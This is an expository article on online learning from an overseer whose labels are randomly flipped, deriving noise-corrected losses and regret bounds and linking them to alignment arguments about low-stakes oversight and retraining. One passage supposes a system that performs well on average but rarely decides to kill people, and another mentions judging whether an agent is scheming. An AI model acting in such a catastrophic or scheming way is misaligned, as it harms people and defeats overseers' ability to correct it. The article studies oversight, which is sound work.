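# Why Random Labelling Errors by an Overseer Raise Regret Only by a Constant Factor

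## What does it mean to learn from an overseer who sometimes mislabels?

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies learners that act and learn at the same time. In the more familiar statistical setting, a developer trains a model on one set of data and tests it on another. An online learner has no separate training phase. It receives data one item at a time and has to act on each item before it finds out how well it did. The theory also does not make the usual assumption that future data will resemble past data. In *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019), an adversary can pick every item, even to make the learner fail.

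Much of the feedback that trains AI systems comes from an overseer, which can be a person, a group of people or another program that marks the system's output good or bad. Some of an overseer's mistakes follow a pattern, as when a rater prefers confident answers to correct ones, and a learner will pick up that pattern. Other mistakes are random. If each label is wrong with the same known probability, below one half, and independently of everything else, these errors worsen the learner's worst-case guarantee only by a constant factor, however many rounds it plays.

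### The protocol

Each round has four steps:

1. An input arrives.
2. The learner acts on it.
3. The overseer labels the result.
4. The learner updates, and the next round begins.

The running example is a model that answers users' questions. In each of T = 10,000 rounds, a question arrives, the model drafts an answer, and it either sends or withholds the draft. It has K = 100 policies to choose from, each a fixed rule for deciding which drafts to send. The overseer labels every draft acceptable or unacceptable, including those the model withholds. A policy's loss for a round is 1 if it would have sent an unacceptable draft or withheld an acceptable one, and 0 otherwise.

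One label determines the loss of all 100 policies, including the 99 the learner did not follow. Resler and Mansour (2018), in *Adversarial Online Learning with noise*, call this full-information feedback and compare it to an investor who puts all his money in one stock each day but sees in the evening how every stock did. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the loss of the action it took. For example, when a website shows a visitor one advertisement, its owner can't see whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The running example would become a bandit problem if each policy wrote its own answer and the overseer read only one of them.

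A standard way to update is the Hedge algorithm (Hazan, 2019, *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*). The learner keeps a weight for each policy, starting at 1. Each round, it picks a policy with probability proportional to the policy's weight. After seeing the losses, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning, so the weight of a policy that keeps erring shrinks toward zero.

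The learner draws its policy at random because an adversary could exploit a predictable choice. Suppose the learner had only two policies, one that sends every draft and one that withholds every draft. An adversary who could predict which policy the learner would follow would make the draft bad whenever the learner was about to send it and good whenever the learner was about to withhold it. The learner would err in all T rounds, while one of its two policies would err in at most half of them. Hazan uses this argument to show that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than twice the mistakes of its best policy.

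### Regret

Counting a learner's mistakes is of little use on its own. If an adversary tosses a fair coin to decide whether each draft is good, every learner will be wrong about half the time, clever or not. So the theory compares the learner with a benchmark that faced the same inputs. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Regret(T) = E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(iₜ) ] − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)

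Here iₜ is the policy the learner follows in round t, and ℓₜ(i) is the loss of policy i in that round. The sums run over all T rounds, and E is the average over the learner's random draws and the overseer's random errors. The term "regret" dates from the early 1950s. Leonard Savage proposed the idea but disliked the word, which he thought "charged with emotion", according to Orabona.

A true label is the judgment that defines good performance, and an observed label is the mark that reaches the learner. The losses in the formula are true losses, which are computed from the true labels whether or not anyone sees them. When the overseer marks a good draft unacceptable, the learner sees the wrong loss for every one of its policies, but the wrong mark does not enter the regret. This makes the problem demanding, because the learner has to do well by a standard it never sees.

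A guarantee on regret is useful when regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If regret grows like √T, the average excess loss per round is √T/T = 1/√T, which is 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.1% after a million. In the long run the learner does about as well per round as the best of its policies, without knowing at the start which one that is. The guarantee is only relative to that policy, so if the best of the 100 policies misjudges 30% of the drafts, the learner may well settle near 30% too.

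### Two models of random error

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird introduced the simplest model of an overseer who sometimes mislabels. Each label flips independently with the same probability ρ, where 0 ≤ ρ < 1/2. This is called symmetric noise, and ρ is the flip rate. At ρ = 1/2, the labels are fair coin tosses and carry no information. If the overseer is wrong more than half the time and the learner knows it, the labels are useful again because the learner can reverse them all.

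Real overseers may err more in one direction. A tired reviewer might approve bad drafts but rarely reject good ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues) studies class-conditional noise, in which true positives flip at rate ρ₊ and true negatives at rate ρ₋, with ρ₊ + ρ₋ below 1. This condition corresponds to the requirement that symmetric noise have an error rate below 1/2. An overseer who approves everything has ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 1, so the rates sum to 1 and the labels are worthless. One rate may exceed 1/2, however. An overseer who rejects 60% of good drafts and approves 10% of bad ones is four times as likely to approve a good draft as a bad one, so a learner can still use the labels.

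Both models rely on strong assumptions. The flips must be independent of one another, every draft of the same true class must have the same chance of being mislabelled, and in the basic version the learner must know the error rates.

### Two thousand wrong labels

Suppose the overseer in the running example now flips labels symmetrically with ρ = 0.2. Over 10,000 rounds, about 2,000 labels will be wrong, and the learner never finds out which. This need not lead to 2,000 extra mistakes, or to a number that keeps growing in step with the wrong labels.

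The guarantee behaves quite differently. Resler and Mansour prove that a learner much like Hedge has regret of at most 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ). They flip each policy's loss independently at random, but the same upper bound holds if all the policies share one random flip per round. With K = 100, the numbers are as follows.

| Rounds (T) | Wrong labels at ρ = 0.2, about | Regret bound at ρ = 0 | Regret bound at ρ = 0.2 | Bound per round at ρ = 0.2 |
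| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 429 | 715 | 7.2% |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,357 | 2,262 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 4,292 | 7,153 | 0.7% |

The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to T, but the bound with noise is 5/3 times the bound without noise in every row. That ratio is the noise factor, 1/(1 − 2ρ). It is "constant" because it does not depend on T, but it can still be large. It is 5 at ρ = 0.4 and 50 at ρ = 0.49.

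The learner can turn each observed label into a corrected loss that equals the true loss on average over the flips. The corrected losses vary more widely than the true ones, and this extra variation produces the noise factor.

### Why alignment researchers care about regret

Alignment research aims to build AI systems that try to do what people want. Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, has argued that a large part of this problem reduces to keeping regret small. He calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions cannot do much harm, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, he argued that when stakes are low and the reward captures what people care about well enough, it is enough to keep retraining the system as it acts. The system may behave badly for a while when its inputs change, but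 its developers can collect judgments on the new inputs and retrain it before the bad behaviour does much harm.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the condition in symbols. With a perfect training objective, the system's total utility can come within a constant times h·k·√T of what an aligned system would achieve, where h is the most utility a single decision can lose and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining. Christiano values each output by the utility that would follow if the system gave that output now and acted as an aligned system would from then on. Replacing the aligned system's decisions with the actual ones, one round at a time, therefore splits the total shortfall into a sum of per-round differences, which is the regret against the aligned system.

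The delay greatly affects how useful the guarantee is. Ignoring constants, with k = 1 and 10,000 decisions the shortfall is at most 100h, or 1% of the worst possible total. With k = 100 the same expression gives 10,000h, which equals the worst possible total, so the guarantee is uninformative until the deployment has run much longer.

Christiano concedes that the proof has a gap for neural networks. They are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights after each batch of data to lower the loss. This method has a √T regret guarantee when the loss is convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no low points other than the lowest. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, and he grants that one usually can't prove much of interest about such models. He expects similar behaviour anyway, because if gradient descent misses the best weights,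 it should do so for aligned and unaligned models alike. He therefore thinks the sensible benchmark is the best model that training can find. This argument is heuristic, and matching that benchmark is little reassurance if training can't find a good model at all.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (2021) proves a regret bound for deep networks, but only for those whose weights stay within a small ball around their starting values, and the ball shrinks as the network gets wider. The running example avoids this difficulty because its 100 policies never change. Each could be a large neural network, and the guarantee would still hold, because it concerns only the choice among them.

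The other, more serious limit is that a regret bound does not cap the harm of a single decision. In the interview, Christiano gives the example of a system that appears to work well but decides, once in a quadrillion decisions, that it is time to start killing people. Its average performance would be excellent despite that decision. One could try to account for the harm by giving a disastrous draft a loss of a million instead of 1, but the regret bound scales with the largest possible loss, so it would then be too loose to be useful over any realistic number of rounds.

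For this reason, Buhl and colleagues put much of their effort into making the stakes low. They imagine an AI research agent that works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the data centre is then reset. They expect the low-stakes claim will probably not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety. As Christiano notes, things can go wrong through thousands of small steps that nobody understands, and retraining corrects only what the overseer recognises as bad.

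A lot therefore depends on the overseer's labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current proposals for supervising very capable systems mostly break hard tasks into smaller ones, and assume that a single human can judge each one clearly and correctly. One such task is deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming. Anyone answering questions like that would probably get some of them wrong.

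Buhl and colleagues allow for error but worry only about systematic errors, because random ones "should wash out over the course of training". According to a footnote, if the trained system still errs in a share s of cases, their bound becomes a constant times h·k·√T + h·s·T. The added term grows in proportion to T, so at s = 2% the bound on average loss never drops below a level proportional to 0.02h, however long the retraining goes on. For random errors to wash out, they must add nothing to that term, even when the overseer gets one label in five wrong.

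## How can a possibly wrong label give a correct estimate of the loss?

A random error is zero-mean if its upward and downward parts balance on average. Suppose the overseer gave each draft a numerical quality score with zero-mean errors. A draft that deserves a 7 might get an 8 on one occasion and a 6 on another, but its average score would still be 7, so a learner could use the scores without correcting them. With a squared loss, if a policy predicts p for a draft that deserves q, the error raises the average loss from (p − q)² to (p − q)² plus the variance of the error. That extra amount is the same for every policy, so it cancels from the regret.

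*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) says that earlier work on noisy rewards in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, assumed that the errors average to zero. The paper studies rewards that flip from one value to another, which produces errors that do not average to zero.

To see why, write +1 for "acceptable" and −1 for "unacceptable". Under symmetric noise, a draft with true label y has an average observed label of

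(1 − ρ)y + ρ(−y) = (1 − 2ρ)y

At ρ = 0.2, the labels of good drafts average 0.6 and those of bad drafts average −0.6. An error can only change a good draft's label from +1 to −1, or a bad draft's from −1 to +1, so both averages shrink toward zero by the factor 1 − 2ρ.

Because the learner knows ρ, it can rescale the labels by dividing each one by 0.6, which gives +5/3 or −5/3. For a good draft, the average label is then 0.8 × 5/3 − 0.2 × 5/3 = 1, the correct value. Every individual label is now wrong. For a good draft, it is either 2/3 too high or 8/3 too low, but the first error is four times as common as the second, so the errors average to zero, which is the sense in which flips are zero-mean.

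Unequal flip rates also shift the average. If good drafts count 1 and bad ones 0, a draft of true value r has an average observed value of ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)r. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use this formula in a survey of the automatic checkers that score language models during training. If good drafts are mislabelled 30% of the time (ρ₊ = 0.3) and bad ones 10% (ρ₋ = 0.1), good drafts average 0.7 and bad ones 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true values, 1 and 0.

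### Solving for the corrected loss

When the loss is a linear function of the label, rescaling the label is enough. Natarajan and colleagues give a correction that works for any bounded loss. For a given policy and draft, let ℓ₊ be the policy's loss if the draft is acceptable and ℓ₋ its loss if the draft is unacceptable. The learner can calculate both, since it knows what the policy would have done, but it doesn't know which one applies.

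The aim is to find two numbers, c₊ to charge when the observed label is "acceptable" and c₋ to charge when it is "unacceptable", so that the average charge equals the true loss whichever way the truth lies. A good draft gets the label "acceptable" with probability 1 − ρ₊, and a bad one gets it with probability ρ₋. This gives two equations:

(1 − ρ₊)c₊ + ρ₊c₋ = ℓ₊

ρ₋c₊ + (1 − ρ₋)c₋ = ℓ₋

To eliminate c₋, multiply the first equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, and subtract. What remains on the left is c₊ times (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which simplifies to 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. The same steps with the roles exchanged give c₋:

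c₊ = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ₊ − ρ₊ℓ₋] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

c₋ = [(1 − ρ₊)ℓ₋ − ρ₋ℓ₊] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

This corrected loss scales up the loss for the observed label and subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label. The derivation doesn't depend on how often drafts are good or how the inputs arise, so an adversary may still choose the inputs.

Under symmetric noise both rates equal ρ, and the denominator becomes 1 − 2ρ. If the loss simply counts errors, then one of ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ is 1 and the other is 0, and the formula reduces to

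corrected loss = (observed loss − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ)

At ρ = 0.2, the learner estimates the loss as (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 4/3 when it observes an error and (0 − 0.2)/0.6 = −1/3 when it observes a success. If the policy erred, the learner observes an error with probability 0.8, so the average estimate is 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1. If the policy was right, the average is 0.2 × 4/3 − 0.8 × 1/3 = 0.

The negative loss assigned to observed successes offsets the loss wrongly added in rounds where the overseer labels a correct decision as an error. Suppose one of the 100 policies makes 1,000 true errors in 10,000 rounds. About 800 of them are labelled as errors, and so are about 1,800 of its 9,000 correct decisions, because the overseer mislabelled those drafts. The learner therefore sees about 2,600 errors and 7,400 successes. The corrected total is 2,600 × 4/3 − 7,400 × 1/3 = 1,000, which matches the true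 number of errors.

### When the overseer errs more in one direction

With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the overseer rejects 30% of good drafts and approves 10% of bad ones. The denominator is still 0.6, but the estimated losses now depend on what the policy did as well as on whether it seems to have made a mistake.

| Policy's decision | Charge if the label is "acceptable" | Charge if the label is "unacceptable" | Average for a good draft | Average for a bad draft |
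| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send | −1/2 | 7/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Withhold | 3/2 | −1/6 | 1 | 0 |

For example, a policy that sends a good draft pays −1/2 with probability 0.7 and 7/6 with probability 0.3, which averages to 0.

An approval separates the two decisions by 2 points and a rejection by only 4/3, because this overseer's approvals are better evidence than rejections. The overseer is seven times as likely to approve a good draft as a bad one, but only three times as likely to reject a bad draft as a good one. Under symmetric noise at ρ = 0.2, either label separates the decisions by 5/3. Without the correction, unequal rates can make a worse policy look better.

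*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to the rewards used to train language models, where a reward of 1 marks a correct answer. At these error rates, an approved answer gets a corrected reward of 3/2 and a rejected one gets −1/6.

### The price is variance

The corrected loss is right on average, but it jumps around more than the true loss. For a given policy and draft, the true loss is a fixed number. Under symmetric noise, the corrected loss takes one of two values that lie 1/(1 − 2ρ) apart, one with probability ρ and the other with probability 1 − ρ. A quantity of this kind has a variance of ρ(1 − ρ) times the squared gap, so

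variance = ρ(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ)²

The gap is the noise factor, which first enters the theory here. The table shows how quickly the variance grows. Its last column gives the standard deviation, or typical error, of a fixed policy's corrected total after 10,000 rounds.

| Flip rate ρ | Charge for an observed error | Charge for an observed success | Variance per round | Typical error of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
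| 0.1 | 1.125 | −0.125 | 0.14 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 115 |
| 0.4 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 245 |
| 0.49 | 25.5 | −24.5 | 625 | 2,500 |

At ρ = 0.2, the estimate for the policy with 1,000 true errors would typically be off by about 67. At ρ = 0.49, it would typically be off by about 2,500 and could easily be negative. The estimate is correct on average in both cases, but at ρ = 0.49 it is useless until the learner has played far longer.

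When the flip rates are unequal, the variance is ρ₊(1 − ρ₊)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)² for good drafts and ρ₋(1 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)² for bad ones. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, these are 0.58 and 0.25. Since the rates are known, the learner can calculate how much of the variance in its data comes from the flips. El Mansouri and colleagues subtract that amount to estimate how much the true rewards vary.

They also measured how often some real overseers err. RM-Mistral-7B, a program that scores computer code, approved 53% of wrong solutions and rejected 23.3% of right ones. These rates sum to less than 1, so the correction exists, but its denominator is only 0.237. The corrected reward for a wrong solution then has a standard deviation of about 2.1, on a scale where the true rewards are 0 and 1. Gupta and Joshi also note that the correction gets noisier as this denominator shrinks.

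### More than two labels

The two equations generalize to any number of labels. The noise matrix T has a row for each true label and a column for each observed label, and each entry is the probability of that observed label given that true one. With two labels, the rows are (1 − ρ₊, ρ₊) and (ρ₋, 1 − ρ₋). If ℓ lists the losses under each true label and c lists the charges for each observed label, the requirement is Tc = ℓ, and the solution is c = T⁻¹ℓ, where T⁻¹ is the inverse of T. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives a one-line proof that averaging over the flips multiplies c by T, and T times T⁻¹ℓ is ℓ.

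At ρ = 0.2, the inverse has rows (4/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 4/3), the same numbers as before. Because T⁻¹ has negative entries, it is not a table of probabilities, so no random relabelling could turn the observed labels back into the true ones. The inverse removes the noise only on average, which is enough for the learner.

Suppose the overseer sorts drafts into three classes, "acceptable", "needs revision" and "unacceptable", and picks one of the two wrong classes at random 20% of the time. A policy that guesses the class is given an estimated loss of 8/7 when its guess differs from the overseer's label and −2/7 when it matches. If the guess is right, the average estimate is 0.2 × 8/7 − 0.8 × 2/7 = 0. If the guess is wrong, the label matches it 10% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.9 × 8/7 − 0.1 × 2/7 = 1.

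van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, extend the method to cases where the observed labels are of a different kind from the true ones. They call noise reconstructible if some linear operation undoes it on average, and show that a corrected loss then exists. For instance, an overseer might skip half of the drafts at random and label the rest correctly. The learner can count each loss it sees twice and each skipped draft as zero.

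With two labels, the matrix has no inverse exactly when ρ₊ + ρ₋ = 1. Take an overseer who approves 30% of good drafts and also 30% of bad ones. For a policy that sends the draft, the two equations become

0.3c₊ + 0.7c₋ = 0

0.3c₊ + 0.7c₋ = 1

No pair of charges can satisfy both. More data cannot fix this, whereas it would eventually overcome a large variance. If the rates sum to more than 1, the denominator is negative and the formula automatically reverses the labels. At ρ = 0.8, an observed error counts as −1/3 and an observed success as 4/3.

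With three or more labels, the matrix can lack an inverse even though the labels carry information. An overseer might always recognise an acceptable draft but toss a coin to label every other draft "needs revision" or "unacceptable". Two rows of the matrix are then identical. The learner can still estimate any loss that is the same for those two classes, such as the loss from sending or withholding the draft, but not a loss that differs between them.

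A matrix that is nearly impossible to invert causes trouble too, since its inverse contains very large numbers. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, the matrix of an overseer who never errs, before inverting. This reduces variance but adds bias. If the true flip rate is 0.4 and the learner mixes the two matrices equally, it acts as though the rate were 0.2. It then assigns a loss of 4/3 when the label is "error" and −1/3 when the label is "success", instead of 3 and −2. The variance falls from 6 to 0.67, but the average estimated loss becomes 2/3 for a true error and 1/3 for a true success, instead of the correct 1 and 0. Wang and colleagues propose a similar compromise between raw and corrected rewards.

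### When the corrected loss stays convex

So far the learner has chosen among fixed policies. More often it adjusts the weights of a single model, which gives each draft a score s and sends it if s is positive. The number of errors is awkward to minimise directly, since a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex stand-in. Common choices are

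- the squared loss, (s − y)²
- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ys))
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys)

All three are convex in s, but their corrected versions might not be. The correction subtracts a multiple of a convex function, and the difference between two convex functions can have several local minima.

Natarajan and colleagues found that this cannot happen if ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ have the same second derivative at every score. The corrected loss then has a second derivative of [(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊]/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) times the original one. This ratio equals 1, so the correction leaves the curvature unchanged.

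The logistic loss meets the condition because its versions for the two labels, log(1 + e^(−s)) and log(1 + e^s), differ only by the linear term s. At ρ = 0.2, the corrected loss for an observed "acceptable" is log(1 + e^(−s)) − s/3, which is the original loss plus a linear term. The squared loss also meets the condition, and its corrected version is, up to a constant, the squared distance from the score to the rescaled label, ±5/3. The Huber loss, which is curved for scores between −1 and 1 and straight elsewhere, meets it too.

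The tilted logistic loss is convex, but it falls without bound as s grows, so a model flexible enough to fit every observed label could drive its corrected loss toward minus infinity by giving ever more extreme scores. Limits on the model's weights prevent this, and the online result of Natarajan and colleagues includes such a limit.

They also tested the corrected logistic loss on six standard datasets, training on flipped labels and measuring accuracy against the true ones. On five of the six, accuracy with flip rates of 0.3 and 0.1 was within 1.5 percentage points of accuracy with both rates at 0.2. On the sixth, a thyroid dataset, accuracy was 80.3% with the unequal rates and 87.8% with the equal ones. They tuned the assumed rates on the noisy data instead of supplying the true ones, so these experiments did not test the exact correction.

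The hinge loss fails the condition. It bends at s = 1 for one label and at s = −1 for the other, so subtracting one version from the other leaves a bend where the slope decreases as s increases. A convex function's slope never decreases, so the corrected hinge loss is not convex. The table gives its slopes at ρ = 0.2.

| Score s | Slope if the label is "acceptable" | Slope if the label is "unacceptable" | Average slope for a good draft |
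| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below −1 | −4/3 | 1/3 | −1 |
| Between −1 and 1 | −5/3 | 5/3 | −1 |
| Above 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

Each of the two middle columns falls at some point, so neither corrected loss is convex. The last column never falls and matches the slope of the original hinge loss.

van Rooyen and Williamson show that the equal-curvature condition is part of a wider pattern. In the losses that satisfy it, the label affects only a straight-line term, and a convex term is common to both labels. The correction changes the first term and leaves the second alone. They prove that losses of this form can stay convex with any number of labels and any reconstructible noise. Even the hinge loss can take this form if the scores stay between −1 and 1, where it is just the line 1 − ys.

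### Why convexity on average is enough online

A learner that trains on a fixed dataset has to minimise the sum of the corrected losses. With the hinge loss, this sum may have several low points, and finding the lowest can be hard. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) offer a way around this for linear models in *Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels*. With enough data, the sum is close to a convex function, so the learner can get close to the best solution by minimising the largest convex function that fits beneath the sum. However, they concede that this function is difficult to compute in general.

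An online learner doesn't need to minimise any such sum. In each round it does the following:

1. It scores the draft with its current weights.
2. It receives the possibly flipped label.
3. It works out the slope of the loss under each of the two labels, and combines the slopes by the same formula as the corrected loss.
4. It moves its weights a small step in the downhill direction, and shrinks them if they exceed the permitted size.

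The current weights depend only on earlier labels. If the new flip is independent of those labels, then the corrected slope, averaged over the new flip, equals the slope of the true loss at the current weights. The regret proof uses convexity only to show that the true loss lies above its tangent line at the current weights. The proof still holds even though the corrected loss for a single observed label is not convex, because the learner only takes a step along the slope of that loss and does not minimize it.

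This difficulty does not arise in the running example, which has 100 fixed policies. The learner's average loss is the sum of each policy's probability times its loss. This sum is linear in the probabilities and stays linear after the correction, so the learner can run Hedge directly on the corrected losses.

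## Why does regret grow only by a constant factor?

Two proofs show how much the extra variance of the corrected loss increases regret, one for a model with adjustable weights and one for a choice among fixed policies. Both start from an inequality that holds for any sequence of labels, correct or not, and use probability only to average over the random label flips.

### Gradient descent with corrected slopes

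Natarajan and colleagues prove the result for a linear model. A vector xₜ of length at most X represents the draft in round t, and a vector wₜ of length at most W holds the current weights. The model's score for the draft is the inner product ⟨wₜ, xₜ⟩. The surrogate loss is convex in the score, and its slope is at most L in absolute value. For the logistic and hinge losses, L = 1.

The learner starts with all weights at zero and follows the four steps given earlier. The corrected gradient gₜ is the corrected slope times xₜ. The learner moves from wₜ to wₜ − γgₜ, where γ is the step size, then shrinks the result to length W if it is longer than that.

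Now pick any fixed weights u of length at most W as a benchmark. Before any shrinking, the squared distance from the new weights to u is

‖wₜ − γgₜ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2γ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + γ²‖gₜ‖²

Shrinking can only bring the weights closer to u, because u lies within the permitted ball. So whenever ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ is large, the step carries the weights toward u. This can't go on for long, since the squared distance starts at no more than W² and can't fall below zero. Adding up all T rounds gives

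Σₜ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ ≤ W²/(2γ) + (γ/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ‖²

This is the standard inequality for online gradient descent, which Natarajan and colleagues take from a 2003 paper by Martin Zinkevich. It would hold even if the gₜ were arbitrary vectors.

The noise enters through the size of gₜ. If the observed label is "acceptable", the corrected slope is (1 − ρ₋) times the slope for "acceptable" minus ρ₊ times the slope for "unacceptable", all divided by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. In the worst case the two slopes have size L and opposite signs, so the two parts add up. Allowing for either label, the corrected slope is at most

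L_ρ = (1 + |ρ₊ − ρ₋|)L / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

The corrected gradient is then at most L_ρX, so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most W²/(2γ) + γTL_ρ²X²/2. The step size γ = W/(L_ρX√T) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is L_ρXW√T.

It remains to get from corrected gradients to true losses. Since wₜ depends only on earlier labels, averaging over the new flip turns ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ into ⟨∇ₜ, wₜ − u⟩, where ∇ₜ is the true gradient. By convexity, this is at least as large as the true loss at wₜ minus the true loss at u. Adding up the rounds gives

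E[ Σₜ ℓₜ(wₜ) ] − Σₜ ℓₜ(u) ≤ L_ρXW√T

for every permitted u, including the best one. The argument would break down if the label in round t had already influenced wₜ, so it needs fresh labels.

Under symmetric noise the two error rates are equal, and L_ρ is L/(1 − 2ρ). The bound is then 1/(1 − 2ρ) times LXW√T, the bound for an overseer who never errs. With L = 1, X = 1, W = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the bound rises from 500 without errors to 833 at ρ = 0.2. These figures are in units of surrogate loss, so they don't directly limit the number of wrong decisions.

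Unequal rates make the bound somewhat worse. With ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1, the noise factor is still 5/3, but L_ρ is 1.2/0.6 = 2 and the bound is 1,000. The factor of 1.2 applies to the hinge loss because its two slopes can both have full size. For the logistic loss, the sizes of the two slopes always add up to 1, so the corrected slope is at most 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 at these rates and the bound is 750.

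### Exponential weights over 100 policies

In the running example the learner chooses among K = 100 fixed policies, and Resler and Mansour prove the bound by following the total weight of all the policies. Let qₖₜ be the probability of following policy k in round t, and let cₖₜ be that policy's corrected loss. Hedge multiplies each policy's weight by e^(−ηcₖₜ), so the total weight changes by the factor

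Σₖ qₖₜ e^(−ηcₖₜ) ≤ 1 − η Σₖ qₖₜcₖₜ + η² Σₖ qₖₜcₖₜ²

The inequality uses the fact that eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² when x ≤ 1. Corrected losses can be negative, so this condition needs checking. With the learning rate chosen below, it holds whenever T is at least (ln K)/4, which means at least two rounds for 100 policies.

If the learner's average corrected loss is high, the total weight shrinks quickly. It starts at K, though, and it can never fall below the weight of any single policy j, which is e^(−η × total corrected loss of j). Taking logarithms and combining the two facts gives

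Σₜ Σₖ qₖₜcₖₜ − Σₜ cⱼₜ ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Σₖ qₖₜcₖₜ²

As with gradient descent, the probabilities in round t depend only on earlier labels. Averaging over the flips therefore replaces the corrected losses on the left with the true ones, and the left side becomes the regret against policy j. On the right, the average of cₖₜ² is the second moment of the corrected loss, which equals the square of the true loss plus the variance. The noise enters the bound only here. Since the corrected loss never exceeds 1/(1 − 2ρ) in size, its second moment is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ)², and

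regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/(1 − 2ρ)²

At first sight noise seems to cost the square of the noise factor. It would, if the learner kept the learning rate that suits correct labels, √((ln K)/T). Multiplying that rate by 1 − 2ρ makes the first term larger by 1/(1 − 2ρ) and takes one factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ) off the second. Both terms then equal √(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ), and the bound is

regret ≤ 2√(T ln K)/(1 − 2ρ)

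In other words, a learner with noisier labels should react less to each one. The table shows how much this helps over 10,000 rounds.

| Flip rate ρ | Retuned learning rate | Bound without retuning | Bound with retuning | Correct labels that give the same bound per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0215 | 429 | 429 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.0129 | 811 | 715 | 3,600 |
| 0.4 | 0.0043 | 5,580 | 2,146 | 400 |

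The last column is (1 − 2ρ)²T. In the bound, 10,000 labels from an overseer who errs 40% of the time count as much as 400 correct ones.

The bound on the second moment is loose. At ρ = 0.2 it is 2.78, while the actual second moment is 1.44 when the policy erred and 0.44 when it was right. Using 1.44 in the proof lowers the regret bound from 715 to 516, and the same refinement at ρ = 0.4 lowers it from 2,146 to about 1,136. The improvement never exceeds a factor of two, so the regret bound still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ρ) as ρ approaches 1/2. Resler and Mansour show that no algorithm can avoid growth of this order.

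It doesn't matter that one wrong label distorts the losses of all 100 policies at once, because the second-moment term in the proof is a weighted average over policies. That term depends on how much each policy's corrected loss varies, not on whether the losses vary together.

### If an adversary chooses which labels to flip

The result is very different if an adversary can pick which 2,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong.

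Suppose two policies, A and B, disagree on 4,000 of the drafts. If A is right on all 4,000, the adversary flips the labels of the even-numbered ones. If B is right on all 4,000, it flips the odd-numbered ones. In both cases the labels match A on the odd-numbered drafts and B on the even-numbered ones, so the learner can't tell which policy is better. Its regrets in the two cases add up to 4,000, so at least one of them must be 2,000 or more. The adversary can therefore add one mistake to the regret for each label it flips, and 200,000 flips in a million rounds would lead to a regret of at least 200,000. If the flips were random, the labels would match the better policy on about 3,200 of the 4,000 drafts, and the learner would soon identify it.

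Ito (2021) observes in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* that a flip changes the learner's loss and the benchmark policy's loss by at most 1 each, so it changes the regret by at most 2. If Hedge has regret of at most 429 measured by the observed labels, its regret measured by the true labels is therefore at most 429 + 4,000 = 4,429. The corresponding figure for random flips is 715.

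The same contrast appears in gradient descent. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, allow arbitrary errors in the gradients, including errors from mislabelled data. For weights in a bounded region, they split the sum that bounds the regret into two parts:

Σₜ ⟨∇ₜ, wₜ − u⟩ = Σₜ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ + Σₜ ⟨∇ₜ − gₜ, wₜ − u⟩

The first sum on the right grows like √T, as before. The second comes from errors in the gradients. An adversary can make each of its terms positive, so k corrupted rounds can add an amount proportional to k. With random flips and corrected gradients, each term is zero on average given the past, so the sum is also zero on average, however many labels are wrong.

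Zhang and Cutkosky also prove a matching lower bound of order √T + k. An adversary can therefore corrupt about √T rounds, or 100 out of 10,000, before the added regret exceeds the ordinary regret.

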